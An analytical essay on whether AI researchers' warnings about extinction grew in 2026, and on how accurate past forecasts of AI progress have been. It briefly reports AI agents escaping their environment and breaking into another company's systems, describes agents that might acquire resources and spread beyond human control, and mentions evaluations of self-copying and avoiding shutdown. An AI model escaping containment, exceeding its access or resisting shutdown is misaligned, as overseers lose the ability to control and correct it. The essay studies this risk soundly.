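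The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In November, Forbes Australia reported that he had warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto.

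It had also become harder to separate builders from futurists inside the companies. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has the job of thinking about the long-run future at a company that builds AI. He described AI agents that might earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

#### Changed minds or louder voices?

These statements do not show that technologists as a whole changed their minds. Hubinger and Christiano are both alignment researchers, so self-selection could explain why they are worried. Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016, so his warnings in 2026 suggest he thought a danger he already recognised had come closer. Coxon and Pachocki are better evidence against the old picture because they worked on making AI more capable, but they are only two people, and their statements do not show when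 they became worried.

Worried researchers reached a much larger audience, but their number may not have grown nearly as fast. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of Coxon's thread by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement when he left OpenAI in 2024. Almost half of the AI researchers who answered the general extinction question in 2023 had already put the risk at 10% or more, though that question did not have Hubinger's ten-year limit and included permanent disempowerment.

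Researchers also had new reasons to change their minds in 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI then paused some of its work on its most advanced models. In September, OpenAI announced that it had created an "automated research intern", which made AI systems that help build their successors seem closer.

The available evidence suggests that people who were already worried became easier to hear, and that some of them came to expect the danger sooner. It cannot rule out a wider change of opinion, because no published survey has asked the same company researchers the same question before and after these events. Anonymous answers would be especially useful. If they changed little while public warnings multiplied, people had mainly become more willing to speak, but if researchers outside safety teams also raised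 their estimates, the change of opinion was wider.

#### The sceptics' reading

According to Tech Brew (2025), O'Donovan and colleagues complained that the range of views among AI researchers was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" in public debate, and added that some of those people lead AI companies. On this view, the warnings of autumn 2026 are better evidence of who can attract attention than of what most researchers think. The UCL survey supports the claim that researchers' views vary, but it took place in 2024 and cannot show what they believed two years later.

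Other sceptics doubt that the companies are sincere about restraint. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a critic of AI, said that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. He was not arguing that the technology is safe.

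Amodei's response to Coxon partly supports this complaint. He said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building. The two men could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a company that stops would make the world safer or leave the work to less careful rivals, so paddo goes too far in concluding that they never disagreed about the facts.

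Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for the warnings from Coxon and the employees who spoke on frominside.ai. He may have gained public attention or the respect of other worried researchers, but he gave up his job, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. Some of his former colleagues publicly called his account "broadly accurate".

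## Whose forecasts about AI have been accurate

Many of the people who estimate the risk of extinction from AI have also forecast what AI would be able to do, and some of those forecasts can already be checked, unlike forecasts of extinction. A group that had clearly done better than the others would deserve more trust on related questions. The existing records cover AI researchers, superforecasters and experts from several fields, but none includes separate scores for futurists on the same questions.

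### Sixty years of predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, and AI Impacts later used these to compare futurists and researchers. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone had given a range. Predictions commonly differed by fifty years, so many of them must be badly wrong.

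Armstrong and Sotala had expected this because experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI get almost no such feedback. It is also harder to predict when progress will happen if it needs a new insight than if it needs only steady work. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They thought its age suggested that it would probably not be solved soon.

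Armstrong and Sotala found that people tend to put human-level AI about twenty years away. Of 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The study found little support for the joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

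The other finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one option. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and at least three others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

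Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation, and Grace published the results:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The data show that the groups made different predictions, but not which group was right, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

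The twenty-year habit looks damning, since a forecast that always stays twenty years ahead can never fail. But it could also be reasonable. Suppose human-level AI depends on an insight that has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it arrives within twenty years is then:

1 − (1 − 0.034)^20 = 50%

A well-informed forecaster would say every year that high-level machine intelligence was twenty years away, until it arrived. The large surveys of AI researchers don't show this pattern, though. Their combined forecast put it 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so the expected date moved earlier.

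A later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), examined five cases in detail, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI, and Kurzweil's forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to Armstrong's announcement, its lessons were that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models do better than expert judgement, and that every kind of AI prediction needs more uncertainty. These lessons are a reason to doubt confident forecasts from both technologists and futurists.

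### The tournament's short-term questions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a fairer comparison, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions at the same time. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

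| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI on all four questions, superforecasters by more. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three results were between 2.2 and 3.5. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are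 closer to one independent result than to four, and the experts' real advantage is much smaller.

The experts' greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own subject. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did on climate technology, and there they were less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts did so by a larger margin.

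Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat the rule of predicting that trends would continue.

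### What AI researchers expected in 2016

AI Impacts has asked researchers since 2016 when AI would be able to do particular tasks. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a post by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked 32 of those forecasts in February 2023. By its count, AI had achieved ten of the tasks, and the researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Some of the forecasts were still far off:

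| Task | Median date given in 2016 | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Yes |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft players using only video of the screen | 2021 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | About 2022 | No |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | Yes |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | Yes |

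AI had achieved four of the eight tasks that the researchers had given it a better than even chance of achieving by then. It had also achieved six that they did not expect until 2026. Progress was faster than they expected in writing and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

The post concludes that the researchers did fairly well. Their Brier score, the average of the penalty (p − x)² used in forecasting tournaments, was 0.21. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each a 28% chance (9 ÷ 32) would have scored about 0.22. By this measure, the researchers were good at guessing how many tasks AI would achieve but hardly better than that person at guessing which ones. However, the post's method put them at a disadvantage because it rounded many of their probabilities down.

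Judging whether AI has achieved a task is also "hard and subjective", according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded the same forecasts. Researchers had evidently noticed some of the delays when they answered again in 2022 and 2023, because they gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares.

Other forecast dates changed widely between surveys. Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while those surveyed in 2019 expected it by 2034. In 2023 the date was about 2030, according to AI Impacts. Even the 2016 date depends on how analysts combine the answers, since the median reply to one version of the question was 2046. When forecasts can move by 25 years between surveys three years apart, there is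 little reason to trust any particular date.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, and researchers expected all but six to be feasible within ten years. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance for the slowest six in these years:

| Task | 50% chance by |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 2035 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 |
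| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 |

The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could accomplish it in less than a year if it chose to. The last task was for AI to take a list of unsolved problems and solve one "without more input from humans".

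A 50% chance by 2050 still leaves some chance of an early success. If the chance were the same every year, the probability of a solution within three years would be:

1 − 0.5^(3 ÷ 27) = 7%

The combined forecast gave about a one in fourteen chance of a solution by late 2026. Forecasters underestimated AI at the Olympiad, possibly because mathematical answers are easier to check than most other work. Field's *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* argues that AI improves fastest at tasks such as programming, where developers can automatically test the results and train systems on them. Researchers in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it produced a major proof, perhaps because the proof is harder for people, but no program can reliably check whether a novel is good.

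### What Field's interviewees expected

In August 2026, Field revisited what the 25 researchers had expected a year earlier. They had suggested milestones that would show AI was close to automating AI research, and Field reports that AI has since passed some of them. One was top performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, and another was an AI system that trains a new model by itself. The company Sakana has built an "AI Scientist" that ran experiments and wrote papers that passed peer review for a workshop. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has built a system in which an agent repeatedly changes code, trains a model and decides whether to keep the change.

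This is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. The interviewees named warning signs, mostly without dates, so nobody can score them as forecasts. The interviews also took place in August and September 2025, after the gold-medal results that July, so the Olympiad milestone had already passed when people named it, unless Field means a later and stronger performance.

Half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view expected companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. Field sees signs of this in the internal OpenAI model that broke out of its container in July 2026, and in the US government's temporary suspension of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. These cases show that powerful models can exist out of public reach, but they don't confirm the forecast, because neither shows that companies have stopped releasing their best models.

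The main dispute among the interviewees is still open. Sceptics said that AI needs a breakthrough in creativity or judgement before it can take over research, and the milestones that Field lists don't show whether they are right. The milestones also don't show whether progress will become explosive, which 16 of the 25 interviewees doubted. According to Field, AI researchers inside the companies also did not expect models as capable as GPT-5 so early.

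### From speed to control

The superforecasters underestimated AI's progress by more than the experts did, and they also gave much lower estimates of the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the tournament data do not support the conclusion that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction too. However, few of the 38 questions were about AI, so a modest link would probably not have shown up.

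Correcting someone's timeline may also change their estimate of the risk very little. In the institute's later project on AI, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, and a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by then. Suppose the sceptic became certain that such AI was coming this century but changed no other belief. The risk would rise to at most:

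0.12% ÷ 0.9 = 0.13%

Almost all of the sceptic's optimism comes from beliefs about what happens after people build such AI. Mathematics test scores are weak evidence about that, because a system that can prove theorems might either accept or resist correction.

The speed of AI progress could still affect the risk indirectly, because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix faults. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance of mass death from AI by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. People who share that view should worry more if they learn that AI is advancing faster than expected. Those who think controlling AI is easy, or impossible at any speed, have much less reason to change their estimates.

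The tournament's next set of questions closes in 2030. Experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. That is another question about the speed of AI progress. A better test of beliefs about control is whether evaluators will find by 2030 that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, which sceptics and concerned forecasters debated in 2023.
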